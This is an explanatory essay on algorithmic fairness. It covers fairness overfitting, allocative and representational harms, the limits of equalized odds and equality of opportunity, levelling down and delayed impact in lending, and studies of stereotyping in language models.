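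Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured how much fairness a predictor loses when it is applied to people outside its training data. They trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with gender as the protected attribute, using ordinary training and three methods that penalize unfairness. Under all four, the networks were less fair on new data than on the training data, especially when they had few training examples. Some of the fairness methods reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

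Their theory explains why equalized odds is particularly vulnerable. They measure a violation by adding the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, and prove that changing one person's record can change this total by at most

2 ÷ (n + 2)

where n is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. In the loan example, this is the 300 repayers in Group 2, so one record can change the total by at most 0.7 percentage points. With only 15 repayers in a subgroup, the limit is about 12 points. The more a single record can matter, the more easily a predictor can look fair in training by fitting a few individuals. For demographic parity, the corresponding limit depends on the size of whole groups, which are always at least as large.

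Laakom and colleagues tested a simple remedy, drawing half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, this reduced one method's gap in approval rates between men and women on new data from 2.6 percentage points to 0.3. Another method's gap fell only from 13.6 points to 12.6. These tests concerned demographic parity. For equality of opportunity, a developer would presumably have to balance the numbers of repayers as well as the groups, but drawing the same 15 repayers more often would add no information about the people they represent.

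## Allocative harm and who gains or loses from equal error rates

An allocative harm occurs when a decision about someone causes them to lose a good or opportunity, or to bear a heavier burden. Equality of opportunity concerns the prediction, but whether a person ends up better or worse off also depends on how someone acts on that prediction and how the action affects the person. Equal error rates guarantee equal treatment only if each of these later steps works the same way for every group.

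### When the label fixes the penalty

Chouldechova analysed the case in which the steps are most tightly linked. Suppose a court gives low-risk defendants a minimum penalty and adds the same extra penalty for everyone labelled high risk. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the share who get the extra penalty is the false positive rate, so their average penalty is the minimum plus the extra penalty times that rate. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

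gap in average penalty = extra penalty × gap in false positive rates

Among people who would reoffend, the same formula holds with true positive rates. If a medium or high COMPAS score added 12 months to a defendant's sentence, then at the rates ProPublica found, Black defendants who did not reoffend would receive an average of 2.6 more added months than white defendants who did not. Among reoffenders, the difference would be 2.4 months.

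The formula also applies to benefits. In the loan example, if a loan is worth $1,000 to anyone who would repay it, repayers gain an average of $800 in Group 1 and $600 in Group 2. Equalizing the true positive rates would eliminate this difference.

Chouldechova also simulated sentences for the Florida defendants, using penalty ranges based on Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants charged with offences of similar gravity, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not. There were too few cases to tell whether this was also true for the most serious charges. The pattern held when the sentence rose in equal steps with the score from 1 to 10. Under that rule, the gap depends on the average scores of people with the same outcome, so equal error rates at a single cut-off would no longer be enough to close it.

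Differences in criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times higher.

### When the same error does unequal damage

The formula assumes that the extra penalty, or the lost benefit, is the same size in both groups. Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers in each group. A refused repayer in Group 1 can borrow from another bank at an extra cost of $500, while one in Group 2 has to use a payday lender at an extra cost of $2,000. A repayer's expected loss is 20% × $500 = $100 in Group 1 and 20% × $2,000 = $400 in Group 2. If the lender still refused 20% of repayers in Group 1, it would have to refuse only 5% in Group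 2 to equalize the expected losses, which would violate equality of opportunity.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise developers for assuming that everyone values a decision equally. They add that the harm from an error depends on what an institution uses the prediction for. If police use facial recognition to find people with outstanding warrants, a false positive can lead to a wrongful arrest. If a government uses it to check that migrants are complying with their visas, a false negative can make someone appear to have broken the rules and get them deported.

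A criterion that compares expected losses, such as fair equality of chances, would address this. But the lender would need to know how much each applicant loses when refused, and it records only its own losses from defaults.

### When a person makes the final decision

Many institutions give a prediction to an official who can ignore it. Even an unprejudiced official may then have a reason to treat the same prediction differently for different groups.

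When the lender in the loan example adjusted its approvals to satisfy equalized odds, it approved 62.5% of repayers in both groups. However, 86% of approved applicants in Group 1 would repay, compared with 63% in Group 2. Suppose a default costs three times what a good loan earns, so a loan officer breaks even when an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying. An officer who sees only the label and the group will lend to everyone approved in Group 1 and to nobody in Group 2. The predictor still has equal error rates, but the true positive rate of the final decisions is 62.5% in Group 1 and zero in Group 2.

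*Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) proves that if a classifier with equal error rates never gives decision-makers a substantial reason to discriminate, it must also come close to predictive parity. When base rates differ, a classifier usually cannot have both equal error rates and near predictive parity.

Officials may also pay little attention to the prediction. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Some teams had a tool that gave each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

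The caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative. When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. They said, for example, that it gave too much weight to a family's history or could not take account of the injury described in the new report. They changed their decision because of a high score in only two cases.

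The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions. With so few reports the estimate is imprecise, and the odds of investigation could still be about three times as high at the top score as at the bottom. The study also covers only one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Still, if officials respond only to extreme scores, equalizing error rates at a mid-range cut-off will have little effect on who gets investigated.

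Other child welfare agencies have made more use of scores:

- Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomized trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Giving supervisors the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest risk and changed little for the others. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.
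- *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that workers without the tool investigated Black children much more often than other children at the same risk. Workers with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Disparities in harm to children fell by half.
- Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that the tool in Allegheny County reduced disparities between Black and White children in investigations and removals from home. Their analysis of false positives and false negatives suggests that both groups benefited.

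The effect can also vary within an agency. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at one child abuse hotline followed the score more closely than colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. A family's treatment could therefore depend on who answered the call. An auditor assessing allocative harm has to calculate error rates from the final decisions as well as the predictions.

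### When there are only so many loans

So far the lender could approve as many people as it liked. Often the supply is fixed, as with hospital beds or university places, so a bed or place given to one applicant is unavailable to another.

Suppose the lender has money for 650 loans and uses the calibrated scores introduced earlier. Without a fairness constraint, it would lend to the 580 people who score 0.9 and to 70 of those who score 0.6, and 564 of them would repay. To satisfy equalized odds, it can lend to all 250 people in Group 2 who score 0.9 or 0.6 and allocate the other 400 loans by lottery among the 480 people in Group 1 who score 0.9. The true positive rate is then 60% and the false positive rate 10% in both groups, and 540 borrowers repay, only 24 fewer than without the constraint.

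Equalized odds causes problems when circumstances change. *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning* (Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia, 2019) tests it against three axioms from fair division, the study of how to share limited goods. Each axiom rules out a change that would seem absurd to the people affected.

Resource monotonicity requires that nobody receive less when there is more to share. Gölz and his co-authors prove that an institution can always satisfy both this axiom and equalized odds, with no further loss of efficiency.

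A rule is consistent if, when some people take what they received and leave, applying the rule again to everyone else changes nothing. Suppose the 250 borrowers in Group 2 take their loans and leave. The other 400 loans all belong to Group 1, so among those who remain, the true positive rate is 60% in Group 1 and zero in Group 2. To restore equalized odds, the lender would have to take loans away from Group 1.

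Only a rule that gives everyone the same chance of a loan always satisfies both consistency and equalized odds. The proof uses consistency to remove everyone from a group except the people with one score, without changing the chance of anyone who remains. Equalized odds must still hold, so the repayers left in the group must have the same chance as repayers in other groups, and likewise for defaulters. But the lender can't tell repayers and defaulters with the same score apart, so both have the same chance. Repayers and defaulters in every group must therefore have the same chance, whatever their scores.

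Population monotonicity requires that nobody be made worse off when a competitor withdraws. Suppose the same 250 people withdraw without taking loans, leaving 650 loans for 1,750 applicants. Everyone left in Group 2 has a score of 0.16, so the lender can only choose among them by lottery, and repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get a loan. Equalized odds then requires that repayers in Group 1 have no advantage over defaulters either. Before the withdrawals, someone in Group 1 with a score of 0.9 had an 83% chance of a loan. A lottery among everyone would give them a 37% chance, and no rule that satisfies equalized odds could give them more than about 40%. Equality of opportunity is less strict, but it would still reduce their chance to 64%, even though they now have fewer competitors.

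Gölz and colleagues prove that combining population monotonicity with equalized odds can, in the worst case, lose almost all of the benefit that equalized odds alone would allow. On 174,047 American credit scores, equalized odds alone reduced the number of good loans by less than 3.5%, but adding population monotonicity made the results almost as poor as a lottery's. They see this as a further argument against equalized odds. In their example, a college has to cut one student's financial aid because another student turned down an offer. The college could avoid this by promising never to reduce an offer, if it were willing to let error rates become unequal as students came and went.

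### Achievable equal opportunity

When capacity is fixed, equality of opportunity can also greatly reduce the number of qualified people selected if an institution knows much more about one group than about another. Suppose a city has 100 places in a programme for gifted children and two districts, each with 1,000 children, 100 of them gifted. In District 1, tests identify the gifted children perfectly. District 2 has no tests, so every child there has the same 10% chance of being gifted.

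To reach as many gifted children as possible, the city would give all 100 places to District 1. Equality of opportunity requires it to reach the same share of gifted children in each district, and in District 2 it needs ten places to reach one gifted child. The city would therefore give about 91 places to District 2 and nine to District 1, and reach only 18 gifted children in total. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that under such conditions the criterion can direct most of the resource to the group the institution knows least about, with no limit on the proportional loss.

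They propose a weaker criterion, achievable equal opportunity. For each group, the institution calculates how many qualified people it could reach if that group received the entire capacity. It must then reach the same fraction of this number in every group:

qualified people reached in the group ÷ most it could reach with all the capacity = the same for every group

The city could reach 100 gifted children by giving all 100 places to District 1, or about ten by giving them all to District 2. If it gives each district 50 places, it reaches half of those numbers, 50 children in District 1 and about five in District 2, for a total of about 55.

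With m groups, the best rule under this criterion always reaches at least 1/m of the number that an unconstrained rule would reach. The institution could satisfy the criterion by picking one group at random and giving it everything, since each group would then get, on average, 1/m of its achievable number. The unconstrained rule can't exceed the achievable number in any group, so the random choice yields at least 1/m of the unconstrained total. For the two districts, this guarantees that the best rule reaches at least 50 gifted children.

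Achievable equal opportunity preserves the programme's total value by accepting the city's lack of information. A gifted child has a 50% chance of a place in District 1 and a 5% chance in District 2, and the city would satisfy the criterion without testing anyone in District 2. Under the original criterion, the city would lose most of the programme's value if it didn't test there, which is the incentive that Hardt and colleagues wanted to create. Achievable equal opportunity is therefore more suitable for an institution that can't get better information than for one that hasn't tried.

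### Levelling down

When a lender can make only a fixed number of loans, a loan withdrawn from someone in Group 1 can go to someone in Group 2. Without that limit, withdrawing the loan may help nobody. In the loan example, the lender equalized the true positive rates by withdrawing a quarter of Group 1's approvals. As a result, 120 people who would have repaid lost their loans, and nobody in Group 2 gained one.

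Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down and illustrate it with a lung cancer predictor that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can reduce the gap by treating Black patients as high risk when the system is unsure. At some point this would produce too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low risk. More of their cancers would go undetected, with no benefit to Black patients.

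Equality of opportunity doesn't require lowering any group's true positive rate. This happens because the software is usually also told to keep the predictor as accurate as possible. Changing the decisions the predictor is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and every group has some of these, so the software tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite an analysis of image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups while lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

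Developers can easily overlook these losses because they often report only the gap. In the loan example, the gap is zero whether the lender approves 60% or 80% of repayers in each group. Reporting each group's rate before and after the adjustment would reveal any loss.

Someone who values equality for its own sake may accept levelling down, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes serves a further purpose. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them, which kept Black residents out as before. By contrast, Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, to hasten the day when every couple could marry. A developer could similarly withhold a system's full accuracy from the majority until the system's owner improved it for everyone else. But fairness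 software levels down without anyone having chosen such a purpose, so Mittelstadt and colleagues think this justification rarely applies.

They recommend requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. Suppose the lender has to approve at least 75% of repayers in each group. Group 1 is already at 80%, so nobody there loses a loan, and Group 2 needs 45 more approved repayers. If the lender only lowers its threshold for Group 2, it has to approve about 281 of the applicants who score 0.16, of whom 236 would default. With the rent payment records described earlier, it could find the same 45 repayers by approving 60 people, of whom 15 would default.

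Where better data exists, it is therefore a convincing reply to the levelling-down objection. A lower threshold also avoids levelling down, but it costs the lender money and may leave the people who get the extra loans worse off.

### What happens to the people who get loans

A borrower who defaults has a damaged credit record and may have been better off without the loan. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) includes this harm in a model of lending.

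In the model, a bank decides who gets a loan, and each borrower then repays or defaults. Repaying raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it by more. People the bank refuses keep the score they had. The outcome of interest is the change in a group's average score after one round of lending. In the simulations, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

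As the bank lends to more of a group, starting with the safest applicants, the group's average credit score first rises and then falls. In the loan example, if the bank approves only the 100 people in Group 2 who score 0.9, the group's average credit score rises by 5.3 points. If it also approves the 150 who score 0.6, as it does now, the average rises by only 3 points. Lending to people with a 16% chance of repaying as well quickly makes the average fall.

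The effect of equality of opportunity depends on how the lender achieves it:

| Lender's policy | True positive rates (Group 1, Group 2) | Change in Group 1's average score | Change in Group 2's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 80%, 60% | +24 | +3 |
| Withdraw a quarter of Group 1's approvals at random | 60%, 60% | +18 | +3 |
| Approve a random half of those refused in Group 2 | 80%, 80% | +24 | −40 |
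| Approve 80 more people in Group 2, found through rent records | 80%, 80% | +24 | +4.5 |

All three adjustments satisfy the criterion, but they leave Group 2's later scores unchanged, much worse or better.

Liu and colleagues prove that the same range of outcomes is possible in general, even when the bank chooses the most profitable way to satisfy the criterion. They assume that defaults cost the bank so much that it lends more cautiously than its borrowers' interests require. Under this assumption, a bank that maximizes profit without the criterion never lowers a group's average score, but it often lends too little. A moderate increase in lending to the disadvantaged group then improves its scores.

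Equalizing true positive rates can harm a disadvantaged group that is a small share of the population. Because the group is small, the bank loses less by making bad loans to its members than by giving up good loans to the majority. It may therefore equalize the rates by lending to the group well past the point where the group's average score starts to fall.

Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose few people in that group would repay a loan, but most of the repayers look very safe. An unconstrained bank might then approve 90% of them and only 80% of the repayers in the other group. The bank may equalize these rates partly by approving fewer people in the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity can't have this effect on a group with a lower approval rate, but it carries a greater risk of lending too much. Neither criterion is always better for the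 group's later scores.

The researchers applied the model to 2003 data on the credit scores of Black and white Americans, which Hardt and colleagues had also used. When a default cost the bank four times what a good loan earned, equality of opportunity changed Black people's average score about as much as profit maximization did, while demographic parity lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much, neither fairness criterion lowered it.

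The case for a fairness criterion is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. Some people who look like poor risks may then be good ones, and the bank can lend to more of them before the group's average score falls. The model also omits part of the harm of refusal because, in the model, people who are turned away lose nothing. Wrongful refusals affect the result only by letting the other group's average score pull ahead, as Group 1's does in the first row of the table, where the gap grows by 21 points.

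If an institution can predict these effects, it can aim for them directly. Liu and colleagues describe a bank that maximizes the disadvantaged group's later scores subject to a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies a similar idea to training. A developer chooses a measure of later impact, and the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that keeps that measure within set limits. Both approaches require a reliable account of how decisions affect people, but a lender's records contain little about what happened to those it refused.

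### How people respond to the rule

Decisions can also change who applies. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model in which the size of a group's customer base depends on how many customers stay and how many new ones arrive.

Suppose 120 new people who would repay apply from each group every year, those the lender approves return the next year, and those it refuses never do. In Group 1, the lender approves 480 of 600 repayers, and the newcomers bring the total back to 600 the next year. In Group 2, it approves 180 of 300, and the newcomers bring the total back to 300. Group 1 would therefore have twice as many repayers indefinitely, even though both groups send the same number of creditworthy newcomers. An auditor who took the base rates as given would overlook that the lender's own rule produces the difference between them.

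The lender could satisfy equality of opportunity immediately by either raising Group 2's true positive rate to 80% or lowering Group 1's to 60%. Under the first policy, the number of repayers applying from Group 2 would grow to 360 after one year and 408 after two, and eventually approach 600. Under the second, the number from Group 1 would shrink to 480, then 408, and eventually approach 300.

People may also choose whether to become creditworthy. Becoming creditworthy raises a person's chance of a loan from their group's false positive rate to its true positive rate. In the loan example, this is a gain of 60 percentage points in Group 1 and 50 in Group 2. If the lender equalizes the true positive rates by approving a random half of those it refused in Group 2, that group's false positive rate rises to 55%, and the gain falls to 25 points. If the lender uses the rent records instead, the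 gain is 67 points. Unlike equality of opportunity, equalized odds makes the gain the same for both groups.

Other models are more favourable to demographic parity than a comparison at a single moment would be. Liu and colleagues describe one by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, in which employers must hire at equal rates from each group for temporary jobs but not for permanent ones. Hu and Chen prove that this requirement can lead to a lasting and equitable outcome in the permanent job market. The proof depends on their assumptions about how workers and employers respond.

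## Representational harm and how it differs from allocative harm

Researchers call a harm representational when it comes from how a system portrays a group. Such a harm can occur even if the system denies nobody a loan, a job or a hospital bed. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, nobody lost money or an opportunity, but the label repeated an old racist insult. Equality of opportunity detects only some representational harms.

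### Where the distinction comes from

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. Crawford brought the distinction to a much larger audience that December, in a keynote at the machine learning conference NIPS. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, her example of an allocative harm was a bank that repeatedly refuses mortgages to women. She defined representational harms as occurring when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource. One of her examples was software that assumes East Asian people are blinking when they smile.

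An allocative harm denies someone a resource, such as a loan, while a system that demeans a group causes a representational harm by lowering the group's standing in society. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, hold that this loss of standing affects every member of the group, which would include people who have never used the system.

Allocative and representational harms also differ in how soon the damage shows. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, describe allocative harms as discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term and diffuse. An applicant who is refused a loan knows it at once. Kong suggests that pictures of male chief executives in search results might discourage girls from business careers, but nobody could trace a particular girl's choice to a particular page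 of results.

A search engine choosing pictures for "CEO" has no outcome that can show whether it chose correctly, unlike a lender deciding on a loan. The share of women in the pictures could match their current share of chief executives, their share of the population or something else. Google changed its results after researchers found that almost all the pictures showed men. Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality such corrections follow.

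Kong argues that no ideal about distributing goods, including equality of opportunity, can explain why representational harm is wrong, because the wrong is not that a group received less of something. Kong appeals instead to relational equality, the ideal of a society in which people treat each other as equals, which Elizabeth Anderson defends. A defender of distributive ideals could reply that self-respect is also a good, and Rawls counted its social basis among the goods that a just society distributes. But even on that view, an error rate would not measure how much self-respect anyone has.

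### Types of representational harm

Katzman and colleagues studied image tagging, in which software attaches words to photos so that people can search for them or blind users can hear what they show. They distinguished four types of harm.

| Type | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treats a social group as natural and fixed | A classifier assigns everyone one of two genders from their appearance |
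| Stereotyping | Applies an overgeneralized belief about a group | A tagger labels female doctors as nurses |
| Demeaning | Portrays a group as less worthy of respect | A tagger labels a religious group's wedding clothes as a costume |
| Erasing | Fails to recognize a group or things central to its identity | A tagger does not label people wearing hijabs as people |

A single output can cause several types of representational harm. Kong describes image classifiers that often mistook the traditional clothes of South Asian bridegrooms for chain mail, which both erased and demeaned the bridegrooms.

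Reducing one type of representational harm can increase another. Removing every gender tag would stop the software from reifying gender, but a photo of suffragists marching might then be tagged only "people", "walking" and "street", which leaves out why the women marched. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends on the use. A social media company might remove a risky tag, while the developer of a tool for blind people might decide that leaving people out of a description is worse than an occasional wrong tag.

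### The output and its effects

These four types describe what a system does. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that such definitions leave out the harm itself, which they say consists of changes to people's thoughts and feelings. Nearly all the definitions they surveyed relied on observable behaviour. In their view, this approach wrongly assumes that people who see a stereotype will accept it. It also groups together effects that need different remedies, since one person may respond to a stereotype by ruling out an occupation and another by becoming anxious about confirming it.

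Chien and Danks suggest adapting established psychological questionnaires, such as one for social anxiety. They concede that surveying users after every chatbot exchange would annoy them and bias their answers, so developers will often have to infer the effects from behaviour. Their proposal therefore changes how developers should interpret behavioural evidence more than what evidence they can collect.

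Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that researchers have often confused a system's behaviour with its effects. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request, and one effect is that somebody passes the salt. They likewise treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and the further entrenchment of a social hierarchy as the harmful effect. An auditor can identify the acts by reading outputs, but would have to study people over time to find out whether, for example, they have withdrawn from public debate.

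The two accounts disagree about whether an insult does representational harm if nobody believes it or is upset by it. Chien and Danks say it does not, because it changes nobody's thoughts or feelings. Corvi and colleagues say it can, because repeating a hierarchy entrenches it at the moment the system produces the output. Their view explains why developers should remove such an insult before anyone studies its effects, but it makes the claim of harm difficult to test.

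### Why equality of opportunity fits badly

Equality of opportunity requires a target, and many outputs have none. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and singular "they". Kong describes software that translated "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, producing "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". The Turkish sentences do not specify gender, so neither "he" nor "she" is the correct translation.

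An auditor could create a target by recording the gender of each doctor the sentences describe. Suppose the software writes "he" for a share q of doctors. On average, it gets the gender right for a share q of the men and 1 − q of the women. These shares are equal only if q is one half, so the software could satisfy the criterion by tossing a coin for each sentence, but it would then misgender half of all doctors. Showing both translations would be better, but the criterion compares the accuracy of guesses, and the software would no longer be guessing.

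Kong's research team asked language models from South Korean companies for stories about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, and the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. An auditor can compare how often each nationality turns out to be guilty, much as in a test of demographic parity. The auditor can't compare error rates, because the murder is invented and there is no record of a true culprit to check the stories against.

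Even where a target exists, the true positive rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose a photo app processes photos of 10,000 Black people and 10,000 white people, and correctly tags 9,900 in each group as "person". It tags the other 100 white people as "statue" and the other 100 Black people as "gorilla". The true positive rate is 99% in both groups, so the app satisfies equality of opportunity.

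Such an error can also be too rare to noticeably affect the rates. If the app tagged ten out of ten million Black people as "gorilla", the group's true positive rate would fall by 0.0001 percentage points. An auditor would have to search for the offensive pairing itself, which Katzman and colleagues call an incidence-based approach. But someone has to think of the pairing in advance, and the researchers doubt that anyone could list every harmful combination.

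A system can also cause representational harm without making any errors. Katzman and colleagues cite taggers that tend to describe men by their professions and women by their appearance. Every tag may be correct, but together they suggest that work matters more for men and looks matter more for women. A tagger that never applied a false tag would satisfy equality of opportunity, but it would still have to select which true tags to show.

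An accurate portrayal can help as well as harm. Chien and Danks point out that showing less-educated people as less creditworthy may correctly describe the economy and help governments widen access to credit. The same association could discourage people from applying for loans. Error rates do not indicate which of these will happen.

Equal accuracy can conceal representational harm. A classifier that labelled every man and woman in a test correctly would have equal error rates, but it would still have no label for non-binary people and would treat gender as visible in a face. Katzman and colleagues list apparently perfect gender tagging as a sign of reification, because nobody can reliably determine gender from a photo.

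They conclude that no single method is enough to measure any of the four types of harm. Besides searching for harmful pairings, researchers can compare how often each group receives a tag, compare accuracy across groups, change one detail of a photo to see whether the tags change, or examine the model's internal workings. Only the accuracy comparison resembles equality of opportunity. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, by Laird, Barocas and colleagues, applied this advice to automatic captions, using several techniques for each of five types of harm.

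### Unequal recognition and quality of service

Error rates do measure representational harm when the harm is a failure to recognize something that is clearly there. "Person" is a correct tag for someone in a wheelchair, so an auditor can compare how often an image tagger recognizes people with and without wheelchairs. This compares true positive rates, and a lower rate for wheelchair users is a form of erasure. The auditor could also compare how often the tagger recognizes male and female doctors as doctors.

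The comparison covers only the tags that a system has. Suppose a tagger can label a crucifix but has no tag for a menorah, the candelabrum used in Jewish worship. An auditor who tested every available tag on photos of Christian and Jewish families might find equal rates and miss that the software can't describe a Jewish ceremony. Katzman and colleagues warn that tagging people as members of a group can expose them to surveillance and violence, so recognition is not always a benefit.

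Some authors put unequal performance in a separate category, quality-of-service harm. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) defines it as a system not working the same for different groups, such as when software detects sentiment in text less accurately for some groups. They separate it because a product can work worse for some people without denying them a resource or portraying them badly. For example, if a dictation program makes twice as many mistakes with one accent as with another, speakers with the first accent spend longer correcting their text.

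In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and concluded that two categories, representational and allocative harm, were too few. They added quality-of-service harms, interpersonal harms and harms to society as a whole. An earlier taxonomy by Su Lin Blodgett instead placed quality of service under representational harm, and Kong treats face recognition that works poorly for Black women as both erasing and demeaning them.

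These categories overlap because one failure can cause several harms. If an employer used that face recognition software to unlock its doors, a Black woman could receive poor service, feel that the company had not considered people like her, and lose pay for arriving late. An auditor could use equality of opportunity to check how often the software recognized members of each group, but would need other evidence to assess the lost pay and the feeling of being overlooked.

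### Whether one harm can occur without the other

Chien and Danks imagine an applicant who gets a loan even though the lender's algorithm labels them a credit risk. The applicant loses nothing material but may come to think less of themselves, and the label may be wrong.

Equality of opportunity would not detect this in the loan example. Suppose the lender gives all approved applicants the same terms but prints "high-risk borrower" on the agreements of those who score 0.6. Among approved applicants who repay, 48 of 480 in Group 1 (10%) receive the label, compared with 90 of 180 in Group 2 (50%). All of these applicants count as true positives, with or without the label, so the label doesn't affect the comparison.

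Allocative harm can also occur without a stereotype. The health algorithm described earlier gave Black patients less help because its developers used the cost of care to measure illness, and would have done so even if nobody involved had held a stereotype about Black patients. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias, which is therefore too strong as a general claim.

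Stereotypes can also lead to material losses. Crawford cited a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who searched for an applicant's name might assume the applicant had a criminal record. Crawford added that the association does harm even if no employer sees it.

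An auditor who examines each system separately could miss this connection. The advertising system does not decide whom to hire, so it has no true positive rate for job applicants. The employer's decisions have a true positive rate, which might be lower for Black applicants, but the auditor could not tell from that rate that advertisements had contributed to the gap.

### Stereotypes and selections in language models

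Researchers can test a language model for both representational and allocative harm. They can ask it which words it associates with a group, and then ask it to choose between members of different groups. If the associations reliably predicted the choices, an auditor could use a quick test of stereotyping to estimate allocative harm.

Bai, Wang and colleagues found some support for this in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025). They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes. In one task, a model assigned words such as "wedding" and "office" to either Julia or Ben. The score was 1 if every word went to the stereotypical name and 0 if the model showed no preference. In a related task, the model decided whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings, with the other leading one on management.

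When GPT-4 completed both tasks in one prompt, each additional point on the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. For example, if the rate of such choices were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. However, the word task may have influenced the choice that followed it, and the researchers had designed the choices to match the stereotypes. The model also wrote the candidates' profiles, so there was no independent evidence about which candidate was better qualified.

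*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) supplied such evidence and got a different result. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class, and collected 8,256 responses from eight models. To measure associations, each model divided 100 points between levels of social status based only on a surname. Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more points for high status than common ones. The models then scored 192 fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Versions of the same application differed only in the applicant's name.

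For five of the models, an elite surname had practically no effect, between −0.02 and 0.03 standard deviations. The other three estimates were less certain, but none showed a large advantage. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20. This is weak evidence either way, because with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result for Gemini 3.6 Flash is more informative because it had the strongest association, at 62 points, but almost no difference in its scores.

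The information available to the models probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier study. Each Chilean application contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main test specified how much weight to give each kind, so a stereotype could add little.

Stereotypes seem to matter much more when a model knows only which groups the candidates belong to. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks. In one task, the models had to decide, for example, whether a member of a high or a low caste should lead a temple committee. On average, the models refused 16% of these prompts. When they answered, they made the stereotypical choice 98% of the time.

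Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to suppress stereotypes on obvious tests while still expressing them on subtle ones. Their figures for GPT-5.4 mini do not fit that pattern. The model refused 23% of the decisions and answered all the others stereotypically, but on sentence completion, a much less obvious test, it chose the stereotype in only 57% of its answers. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, it could have stereotyped in up to 77% of the decisions, compared with at most 56% of the sentences. The results show more clearly that a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another.

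Short tests may not predict stereotyping in ordinary writing. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three standard tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with longer texts from seven models, including bedtime stories and English exercises for learners. The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased in the longer texts no more often than would be expected by chance.

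A general association can also wrongly predict which group a model's decisions will favour. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, found that seven models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". They then asked each model to give a medical appointment to one of two fictional patients, one transgender and one cisgender, using 100 pairs, each presented in both orders. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health appointments, the opposite of what the negative associations would predict, while most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology. These choices match narrower stereotypes about which patients need which services.

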